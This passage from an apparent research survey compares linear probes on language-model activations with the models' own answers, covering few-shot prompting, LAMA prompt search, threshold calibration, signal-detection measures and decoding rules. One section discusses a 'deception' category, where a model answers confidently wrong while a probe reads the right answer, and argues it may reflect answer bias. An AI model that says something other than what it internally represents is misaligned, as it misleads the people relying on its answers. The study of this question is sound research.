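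The few-shot prompt also beat the intervention, with 49.5% of answers true and informative against 43.5%. The two scored about the same on truth alone, but the intervention's answers were less informative. Combining them gave 51.4%. The intervention added 13 points to the baseline prompt but only about 2 to the few-shot prompt, and it did not improve the few-shot prompt's multiple-choice score. The simplest explanation is that both methods push the model towards the same kind of answer. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a prompt with 50 examples from TruthfulQA clearly outperformed a model trained on human feedback.

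The drop in the gap from 51.7 to 33.8 points is only a rough estimate and could be too large or too small. The two accuracies still measure different things. The probe also learned from about 4,700 labelled pairs, far more than the prompt could hold, so a longer prompt or a more capable model might close more of the gap.

Other problems suggest that the true reduction is smaller. Li and colleagues gave the examples only to the model and trained the probe on question–answer pairs without them, but examples can help probes too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes on Llama-3.1-8B generally became more accurate on MMLU and TriviaQA when solved examples preceded the question. On MMLU, partly wrong examples helped almost as much as correct ones, which suggests that the probes benefited from the context the examples set, not the facts in them.

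TruthfulQA also contains groups of near-identical questions. One question asks where it never stops snowing and another where it never stops raining, and the reference answer to both is that no such place exists. If one of them is among the examples, the model can answer the other by copying the pattern. Seeing 41 solved questions could also teach a model that the expected answer usually denies the premise, which would raise its score without showing that it knows more about the questions' topics.

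The number of examples is uncertain. The paper's main text gives 5% of the questions but an appendix gives 10%, possibly because the method set aside another 5% for validation.

### A smaller model and a cleaner comparison

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoid several of these problems, although their task tests logic rather than factual recall. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit that changed the meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe scored 89.8% on the same trials, always on logical structures that it had not trained on.

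Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 81.9%. On the same items and with the same metric, this reduced the gap between the probe and the generated answers from 39.8 points to 7.9, a drop of about 80%.

Villuri and colleagues also measured how the examples changed the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on each trial. Without examples, the margins were centred 4.64 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the cut-off. With examples, the centre was only 0.01 standard deviations from the cut-off. The ranking of trials by margin changed much less, with a correlation of 0.79 between the rankings with and without examples. The model could already rank valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, and the examples mainly corrected its bias towards "yes".

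It is unclear how much of this carries over to TruthfulQA. Free-text answers can go wrong in many more ways than yes/no answers, which have one obvious bias to correct. Four examples closed most of the logic gap, while about 41 questions closed a third of the TruthfulQA gap, which is consistent with that difference.

### Prompt search for factual recall

Researchers were trying to get better factual answers out of fixed models well before they compared those answers with truthfulness probes. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". A model passes an item if it ranks the right word first. Most of this early work used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in text. These models are now obsolete, but the same problems affect few-shot baselines today.

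Each type of fact in LAMA, such as place of birth, had one handwritten sentence pattern. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from sentences with different wording, so its score on one pattern is only a lower bound on what it knows. To collect alternative patterns, they searched Wikipedia for phrases that link the two halves of known facts, and they paraphrased existing patterns by translating them into German and back. They then picked the best patterns using facts from the public database Wikidata that were not in the test.

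Small changes in prompt wording greatly affected accuracy. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points, and replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised it by 60 points. Averaged over all 41 relations, the best single patterns raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of patterns raised it to 39.6%.

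Jiang and colleagues also noticed that a few answers are very common. More than half of the answers about native language are "French", and always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%. They therefore reported a second accuracy that gives every distinct answer equal weight, which lowers that strategy's score to 2.2%. By this measure, the best single patterns for BERT-base scored 22.8%, the same as the handwritten ones, so the three-point gain had come from common answers. The weighted combination still gained, but by less than four points.

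Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of the pattern with vectors and tuned them on training facts, a method they called OptiPrompt. It scored 48.6% on LAMA, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for the best sequence of actual words. They then asked how much of that score the training facts could explain without BERT.

A classifier that saw only the training facts and the words in each subject's name got 24.6% of LAMA right. It could learn, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, or that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. OptiPrompt also got some correct answers from a network with random weights, which has no knowledge to recall. One AutoPrompt pattern for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test.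 AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, because 72% of the training facts about continents had that answer.

Zhong and colleagues then labeled each test fact "easy" if any of three models without BERT's trained knowledge could predict it from the training facts, and "hard" otherwise.

| Prompt for BERT-base | Easy facts, % | Hard facts, % | All facts, % |
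|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Patterns from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

When the two groups are weighted by size, the easy facts account for roughly five sixths of AutoPrompt's improvement over the handwritten patterns and nearly two thirds of OptiPrompt's. OptiPrompt still gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so better prompts brought out knowledge that the handwritten ones missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable by means they didn't try. BERT may also actually know some of the easy facts.

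Optimised prompts can raise the model's score by showing it which answers are common, and a supervised probe can learn the same thing from its labels. The split into easy and hard items would work for probes too. If a probe beat a few-shot prompt only on items that a classifier without the model's activations can also get right, its lead would be weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

Later work used prompts closer to today's few-shot prompts. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) prompted models with examples of known facts in natural-language templates, without describing the task. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what models recall when they generate text from left to right, as current chatbots do.

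### When examples do not help

Adding labelled examples to a prompt does not reliably improve a model's judgements. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared probes on a version of GPT-4o with the model's own yes/no judgements on four tasks. These were detecting harassment, detecting violence, classifying film reviews, and judging whether the model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, were correct. Putting between 1 and 32 randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt gave no benefit, and on harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the judgements worse. With enough training data, the probes beat the zero-shot judgements on all four tasks, by a substantial margin on SimpleQA.

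The SimpleQA result is among the more direct tests of the gap on factual questions, because the probe and the model judged the same answers and Tillman and Mossing scored both by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it depends only on ranking. If few-shot examples mainly correct a bias towards "yes", as in the logic experiment, AUROC will not reflect the improvement. The null result therefore shows that the examples did not improve the model's ranking of answers, but they might still have improved its accuracy.

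Tillman and Mossing also think their estimates for the model are probably too low. They put little effort into wording the prompt and did not let the model reason before answering. The moderation examples were hundreds of tokens each, so the length of the prompt may itself have hurt the model's performance. They also found that probes were more accurate, especially when training data was scarce, if they added a question about the task after the passage and read the activations at the end of that question. Clearer instructions can help the probe as well as the model, so a comparison that improves the prompt for only one of them is unfair.

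Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used many more examples, on a non-factual task. They asked Qwen3.8 27B to predict how strongly a speaker would stress each word when reading a sentence aloud, on a three-level scale. Accuracy was 58.6% with no examples and 62.0% with 500, which took up to 146,000 tokens. A linear probe reached 66.7%, so the gap shrank from 8.1 points to 4.7. But a lookup table that gives each word its most common label also scores 62.0%. The labels partly reflect how one particular reader happened to speak, so there may be little the model can learn from examples.

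A badly chosen example can mislead a model. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. Probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models scored between 50% and 70% with one worked example in the prompt. In that example the correct number came second, and Llama-2-7B always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, it always answered with the first, so it was copying the position of the answer and ignoring the values.

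Every model improved when given up to five examples, in which the correct answer alternated between the two positions. The gains levelled off at about five examples, and the models still struggled with numbers of nearly equal size. Yuchi and colleagues base their main comparison on the prompt with a single example, because they think numeracy should be innate and should not need many demonstrations. That prompt is a reasonable test of innate numeracy but a weak basis for a claim about what the models can say, since the same models could do better with a better prompt. Yuchi and colleagues write that in hindsight they should have varied the prompt format and the examples across the test questions.

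### Choosing a prompt on held-out data

Since prompts matter this much, experimenters have to try several, but the test score of the best one tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 32 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and an experimenter scores each one on the same 200 test questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above the true value, or about 57%. Scores on the same questions are not independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but not zero.

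Few-shot prompts should be tuned and tested on three separate sets of questions. One supplies the examples, a second is used to choose the prompt, and the third is the test set, on which the chosen prompt runs once. Near-duplicate questions should stay in the same set, or answers from the examples will leak into the test on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis followed this procedure for the commercial models in their study. They compared three instructions, three answer formats and up to ten examples on 500 development sentences, then ran each model's best setting on the test sentences, except for GPT-5.5. They ran that model with the setting chosen for GPT-4o, so its score of 58.8% may be a little low.

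It also matters which summary of the prompts the experimenter reports. If a(t) is the accuracy of prompt t, at least four numbers could serve as the model's score:

- **A typical prompt:** a(t) for the one prompt that the experimenter happened to write. Most published gaps use this.
- **The average over prompts:** the mean of a(t), which estimates what a user gets from an arbitrary reasonable prompt.
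- **The best prompt:** a(t) on the test questions for the prompt that scored highest on the selection questions.
- **Any prompt:** the share of questions that at least one prompt gets right. No user could obtain this score, because it takes the answer key to know which prompt to trust.

Jiang and colleagues reported three of the four for LAMA, plus a weighted combination of prompts. They did not report the average accuracy of their prompts.

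| Score on LAMA | BERT-base, % | BERT-large, % |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt for each relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Any prompt correct | 52.6 | 56.1 |

BERT-base gets between 31% and 53% of the same facts right, depending on the row. The last row is too generous because it counts lucky guesses. A model with an independent 2% chance of guessing a fact under each prompt would get it right at least once in 40 prompts about 55% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes across prompts, so the inflation in LAMA is surely smaller than that, but 52.6% still can't be treated as a measure of knowledge without correcting for it. Jiang and colleagues chose the patterns within each row using separate facts, but the table reports the best of four ways of generating patterns, selected by test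 score, which inflates the results a little more.

The weighted combination does not average accuracies across prompts. It combines the log-probabilities that the model gives each answer under several prompts and then picks one answer, so a bias that appears under only one wording partly cancels out. Averaging a multiple-choice score over several option orders works on the same principle. The combination is a legitimate behavioural baseline because it uses only the model's output probabilities and an experimenter can fix the weights in advance. The weights may not need to be specific to the model, since BERT-base scored 40.1% with weights learned on BERT-large, slightly more than with its own.

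The best prompt, or a fixed combination of prompts, is the right comparison for a claim that a model's outputs cannot show what its activations contain. The average over prompts suits a narrower claim about what users will typically see. *Inference-Time Intervention* compares its best probe out of 1,024 with a single standard prompt, which favours the probe. Its few-shot result is a better baseline, but it uses only one set of examples in one format, and Li and colleagues do not report a search for a better one.

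## Biased yes/no readouts and what calibration recovers

Four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on a logic task from 50% to 81.9%, mainly by correcting its bias towards "yes". An experimenter can correct the same bias without changing the prompt, by adjusting how probable "yes" has to be before it counts as the model's answer. Moving this cut-off closes the gap between a model and a probe if the cut-off is the only cause, but it can't fix probabilities that rank the statements in the wrong order.

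### Good ranking with chance accuracy

Suppose an experimenter shows a model some statements and asks whether each is true. The margin for a statement is

m = log P("yes") − log P("no").

Greedy decoding limited to "yes" and "no" answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. This invented example has three true and three false statements.

| Statement | Correct answer | Margin | Answer at threshold 0 | Answer at threshold 2.15 |
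|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3.1 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 2.6 | yes | yes |
| C | yes | 2.4 | yes | yes |
| D | no | 1.9 | yes | no |
| E | no | 1.5 | yes | no |
| F | no | 0.8 | yes | no |

At the default threshold the model answers "yes" six times and scores 50%. Raising the threshold to 2.15 brings the score to 100% without changing the weights, prompt or margins. The AUROC is 1 in both cases because every true statement has a higher margin than every false one. The error on statement D even looks confident, since a margin of 1.9 gives "yes" 87% of the probability the two words share.

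A linear probe avoids this problem because it learns its own cut-off. The model's margin is also a weighted sum of activations, u · h, where h is the activation vector after the last layer and u is the difference between the weights for "yes" and for "no". The model therefore answers "yes" if u · h > 0, while a typical probe answers "yes" if w · h + b > 0, with both w and b fitted to labelled data. Calibrating the margin adds a fitted b to the model's rule without changing u.

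An experimenter can choose the threshold that works best on separate labelled questions, or set it from an assumed class balance. An experimenter who knows that half the statements are true can use the median margin, which is 2.15 here, without knowing which half. If the assumed balance is wrong, this rule makes errors even when the ranking is perfect. Its accuracy is then 1 − |π − 0.5|, where π is the share of statements that are true, so it scores 80% if 70% are true. The rule also needs a batch of statements, so a user can't apply it to a single question.

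*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for separating ranking from threshold. They come from signal-detection theory, which models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some level. If H is the share of true statements that get a "yes", FA is the share of false statements that get a "yes", and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, then

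d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the margins of true and false statements lie. The criterion, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between them, and is negative when the model leans towards "yes". With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed margins,

accuracy = ½ Φ(d′/2 − c) + ½ Φ(d′/2 + c).

A model with d′ = 1.72 scores about 80% when c is 0, 66% when c is −1.3 and 52% when c is −2.6. If it answers "yes" to everything, H and FA are both 1, so d′ can't be computed from its answers, and its 50% accuracy is compatible with any ranking from useless to perfect. The same assumptions link AUROC to the accuracy at the best threshold, which is Φ(z(AUROC)/√2).

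### Where the bias comes from

Examples in the prompt can create a bias as well as remove one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training data. With three positive examples followed by one negative one, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

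These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities together. In one case, the model called too many reviews positive at the usual 50% cut-off, but a cut-off of 68% gave 94% accuracy on validation data. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without any labels by replacing the review with "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". They then divided each label's probability by the probability it had received for "N/A", which made the labels equally likely for that input.

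The bias doesn't always favour "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to classify legal texts. When he changed English questions from a choice between two named options to a yes/no question about the first option, "no" answers rose by 31% to 203% compared with choices of the second option in the original format. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers when he asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and tested only one wording per condition.

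*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten more recent frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas and found that response biases were widespread among them too, but differed from model to model. An experimenter therefore can't apply one model's correction to another. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the results don't show how much the biases would reduce accuracy on factual questions.

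### Calibrated zero-shot baselines

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, adapted the method of Zhao and colleagues for comparisons with probes. Their version, calibrated zero-shot, answers "yes" only if the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by more than γ. They set γ so that the two answers came out equally often, matching the balanced labels in their datasets.

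Testing Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fairly required this calibrated baseline. CCS is a probe that trains without labels. It takes each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for weights on the activations that give the two versions probabilities summing to one, with one of them close to zero. Before training, it subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "no" versions. This removes the overall effect of the answer word, much as γ does for the output, so comparing CCS with an uncalibrated model would have favoured CCS.

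| Accuracy, % (ten datasets, about nine prompts each) | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised linear probe | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

Calibration cut CCS's lead over the model's answers by about half, from 8.4 points to 4.0. It cut the supervised probe's lead by only about a fifth, from 20.9 points to 16.5. These figures are averages over prompts, not results for the best prompt. Many of the datasets test sentiment, topic or inference instead of factual recall.

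Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, and UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Calibration still forced an even split between the two answers, so the drop must have come from a worse ranking of the examples. CCS's accuracy did not fall.

*The Geometry of Truth* also reports a case in which calibration recovered little. Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with few-shot prompting on simple true and false statements, such as claims about cities and translations. They tried different numbers of examples, resampled the prompts to maximise performance, and set the threshold so that half the statements were classified as true. Calibrating the threshold improved performance by a few percentage points, but they still called the baseline "surprisingly weak" and left it out of their main results.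 Because they tuned both the prompt and the threshold, their result is better evidence of a ranking gap than a result from a single zero-shot prompt would be.

### Confidence and disagreement in Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probe's lead to better calibration, by which they meant how well its confidence matched its accuracy, not where its threshold lay. The two senses of calibration overlap when the errors are all in the same direction. For example, a model that assigns "yes" 87% probability on false statements is overconfident and has a misplaced threshold.

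Their 2023 experiment used models that were already old. For BoolQ and CREAK, they rescaled the model's probabilities so that "true" and "false" summed to one. For SciQ, they compared the correct answer with one wrong answer. The linear probe read the last layer's final activation. They also took a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_query, and chose λ on 500 validation questions.

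| Dataset and model | Model's probabilities ("query"), % correct | Probe, % correct | Weighted average, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging added 1.9 points to the probe, while the probe led the model by 4.5 points. Liu and colleagues describe the gain from averaging as nearly as large as the probe's lead, which overstates their results.

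They sorted questions by the probability that the probe and the query each gave the correct answer, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. This makes a grid of nine cells, and they named the main kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the query do well on different questions, so that one is confidently right where the other is unsure.

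A threshold bias alone could put examples in the first two cells, without any deeper conflict between the probe and the model's answers. In the invented example, statement D would count as "deception" if a probe confidently called it false, even though the model's own margin ranked D below every true statement. This may have happened on CREAK, where both models scored near 50%, as they would if they gave nearly the same answer every time.

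The BoolQ result may also reflect a bias. GPT2-XL and GPT-J both scored exactly 61.8%, and always answering "yes", BoolQ's more common answer, would score about 62%. Liu and colleagues don't report how often each model answered "yes" or what it would have scored with a corrected threshold, so their results can't confirm or rule out either bias. They mention trying other query formats without seeing striking changes, but their main results use one template per experiment.

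### Answer, margin and probe on the same logic questions

Villuri and colleagues ran the comparison that Liu and colleagues left out, scoring the written answer, the margin and the probe on the 1,200 logic questions for three sizes of Qwen3.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice between YES and NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
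| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered "yes" to everything, but its margins ranked the conclusions well. Under the normal approximation, the margin's AUROC of 0.887 implies a best accuracy of about 80%, and the probe's 0.964 implies about 90%. Villuri and colleagues measured 81.0% and 89.8%. The larger models had almost no threshold error, but the 8B model's written answers were worse because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO.

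Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on questions from 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, in rotation. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. The "N/A" method of Zhao and colleagues reached only 55.9%, because this bias depended on the question's real content. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar bias and 63–75% where the biases differed by two standard deviations.

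They then varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models, giving 120 combinations. In the 90 with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The other 30 used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one of these, the 4B model's AUROC was 0.03, meaning it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Reversing the answers would fix this, but moving a threshold cannot.

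A probe might recognise an invalid conclusion because it sounds odd, without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its signal came from the conclusion alone. When the false conclusion used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe also used some of the logic. Baselines that saw only the text did worse, with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a general-purpose text encoder.

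To remove such cues altogether, they used a spatial task, describing an ant's moves on a grid and asking whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again always answered "yes". On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On paths of four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581.

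The easier paths don't fit Villuri and colleagues' main claim that the gap is mostly a threshold error. By the normal approximation, the best threshold would give about 56% accuracy for the margin and about 65% for the probe, so correcting the threshold would recover only about six of the probe's 15 points above chance. Their claim fits a 1.7B model better, since a fitted threshold raised its accuracy on the spatial task from 52.5% to 70.9%.

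Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. When two frontier models graded the 4B model's conclusions under strict grading, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818. Most wrong conclusions were fragments, which are easy to spot.

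Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, while the frontier models, grading strictly, accepted 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on how the text looks, so a probe that has learned only about appearance can seem to predict correctness. These results are a reason to report a baseline that uses only the visible text, though they come from synthetic logic exercises on models of at most 8 billion parameters and don't show that probes on factual answers rely on the same cues.

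### *Causal Tongue-Tie*

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report one of the largest gaps between a probe and a yes/no answer. They tested Qwen2.5 in seven sizes up to 72 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B on short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked whether one thing causes another. A probe trained on stories that agree with common sense scored at least 96.9% on the contradictory stories for every model. The models' yes/no answers scored between 35.0% and 52.5% on 80 questions.

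Ding and Zhang tried to calibrate one model, Qwen2.5 7B, with temperature scaling and Platt scaling, but the results are inconclusive. Temperature scaling divides the margin by a constant, so it can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Platt scaling fits a slope and a threshold to labelled examples. It moved the threshold to about −6.15, but they dismissed the result as degenerate because the calibration examples were perfectly separable. Perfect separation would mean that the margin ranked those examples perfectly, as we would expect if the only error were in the threshold.

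They write in the main text that Platt scaling stayed close to the original failure, but in the appendix that it raised the rate of "yes" answers. That increase can't show better ranking. "Yes" appears to have been correct for every item in this test, and a low enough threshold would raise the rate without changing the ranking. They report no AUROC for the margin.

Their other figures suggest that a threshold can't explain everything. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered "yes" to all 80 of the main questions, so its answers can't show whether it ranks true items above false ones. Qwen2.5 7B answered "yes" to 70% of them, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false items) of 51.0%. These figures imply that it said "yes" to about 71% of the questions where "yes" was correct and 69% of those where it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.06. If the normal model holds, no threshold would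 help much. The estimate is rough because it comes from 80 questions.

A different question format closed the gap. When Ding and Zhang asked the models to choose between two arrows, cause to effect or effect to cause, Qwen2.5 7B scored 98.8%. Their appendix describes the correct arrow as option A, so a preference for "A" could have inflated this score. That preference probably doesn't explain the whole score, because the model scored below 40% on a version of the yes/no question in which "A" was also the correct answer.

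The probe's score is also open to doubt. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned is partly confounded with question format, and say that their claim rests on a more controlled set of items. On those items, the probe and Qwen2.5 14B's ordinary yes/no answers were both correct every time, so there was no gap between them.

### How much is threshold and how much is ranking

A calibrated score splits a probe's lead into two parts:

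A_probe − A_default = (A_calibrated − A_default) + (A_probe − A_calibrated).

The first bracket is what the threshold recovers. The second is the lead that remains because the probe orders the items better.

| Experiment | Total lead, points | Recovered by threshold | Left to ranking | Threshold's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, mean of five models | 20.9 | 4.4 | 16.5 | 21% |
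| Burns and colleagues, GPT-J | 24.9 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 11% |
| Burns and colleagues, UnifiedQA | 13.0 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 28% |
| Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 39.8 | 31.0 | 8.8 | 78% |
| Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B (forced choice) | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 15% |

The threshold explains most of the probe's lead only for the 0.6B model on logic questions, where the bias was extreme. Elsewhere it explains between a tenth and a third of the lead. The part of the lead that comes from ranking can still shrink under a better prompt, because a prompt can change the order of the margins as well as their average, and Burns and colleagues did not search for the best prompt. That part also includes whatever the probe learned about the dataset from its labels.

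Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ding and Zhang report enough to fill in a row. Both groups could supply the missing numbers without new data by recording the margin for each item and computing the margin's AUROC. Tillman and Mossing already used AUROC for SimpleQA, so the probe's lead there comes entirely from better ranking.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also reports poor ranking, this time in detecting errors in a model's worked solutions. Uncertainty scores computed from the model's output probabilities were mostly near chance, and the best, for Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.622. By the normal approximation, even an ideal threshold on that score would give only about 59% accuracy on a balanced set. But these scores measure how unsure the model was while writing, which is a weaker behavioural test than asking it whether the solution contains an error.

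## Greedy decoding, sampling and scoring the sampled answers

Moving a threshold can correct a yes/no answer. When a model has to write out a name instead, its accuracy also depends on the decoding rule, which picks one answer from all those the model gives some probability. Researchers usually compare a probe with a single greedy answer, but other rules give a different generation accuracy with the same weights and prompt.

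### One model, several accuracies

Suppose a question asks who wrote a novel, the correct answer is Mary Bell, and the model gives "John" a probability of 0.60 as the first word and "Mary" 0.40. After "John", the model spreads its probability over three surnames, but after "Mary", it puts nearly all of it on "Bell".

| Full answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mary Bell (correct) | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
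| John Reed | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| John Hall | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 |
| John Cole | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Mary Shaw | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

Greedy decoding picks "John", the most probable first word, then "Reed", and is wrong every time. It misses the best complete answer because that answer starts with the less probable word.

A single random sample is right 38% of the time. That figure depends on the temperature, which divides every token's score before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Higher values make unlikely answers more common, and values near zero turn sampling into greedy decoding.

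A majority vote draws several samples and returns the most common answer. With three samples it returns Mary Bell about 42% of the time, if ties are broken at random, and with 1,000 it almost always does. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as estimating the model's distribution over answers. As samples accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, so accuracy stops improving. On TriviaQA, *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports majority-vote accuracies of 70.9%, 72.9% and 73.1% as the number of responses rises.

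The experimenter can also score each sampled answer by the probability of its whole text, P(a | q) for answer a and question q, rather than count how often it appears. Choosing the highest-scoring sample gives Mary Bell if that answer appears even once.

None of these rules is always better than a random sample. If the correct answer were Mary Bell, and the model gave her a probability of 0.38 and John Reed 0.50, greedy decoding, voting and P(a | q) would all return John Reed every time, while a random sample would be right 38% of the time.

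Beam search looks for a probable answer with less computation. It keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step, so in the example it would keep both "John" and "Mary" and end with Mary Bell. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compared it with other decoding rules on eight combinations of model and dataset, using an automatic score for whether a summary is faithful to its source text. Beam search beat greedy decoding in all eight, by 0.7 to 9.2 points, and greedy decoding beat random sampling by 7 to about 40 points. Summarising a text is a different task from recalling a fact, but the rules rank in the same order in the factual experiment below.

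### The *Inside-Out* experiment

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed comparison of a probe with different decoding rules on factual questions. They used three instruction-tuned open models that were current in 2024: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model got about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in Wikidata. They kept four types of question that are hard to guess and have one clear answer: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book.

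For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers by hand.

Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged every candidate against the reference answer by following a fixed series of steps. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its judgments themselves. Depending on the type of question, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it missed almost no correct ones. Accepting only exact matches with the reference would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, because models word the same name in different ways. Strict string matching could therefore create a large gap between probe and generation that is unrelated to what the model knows.

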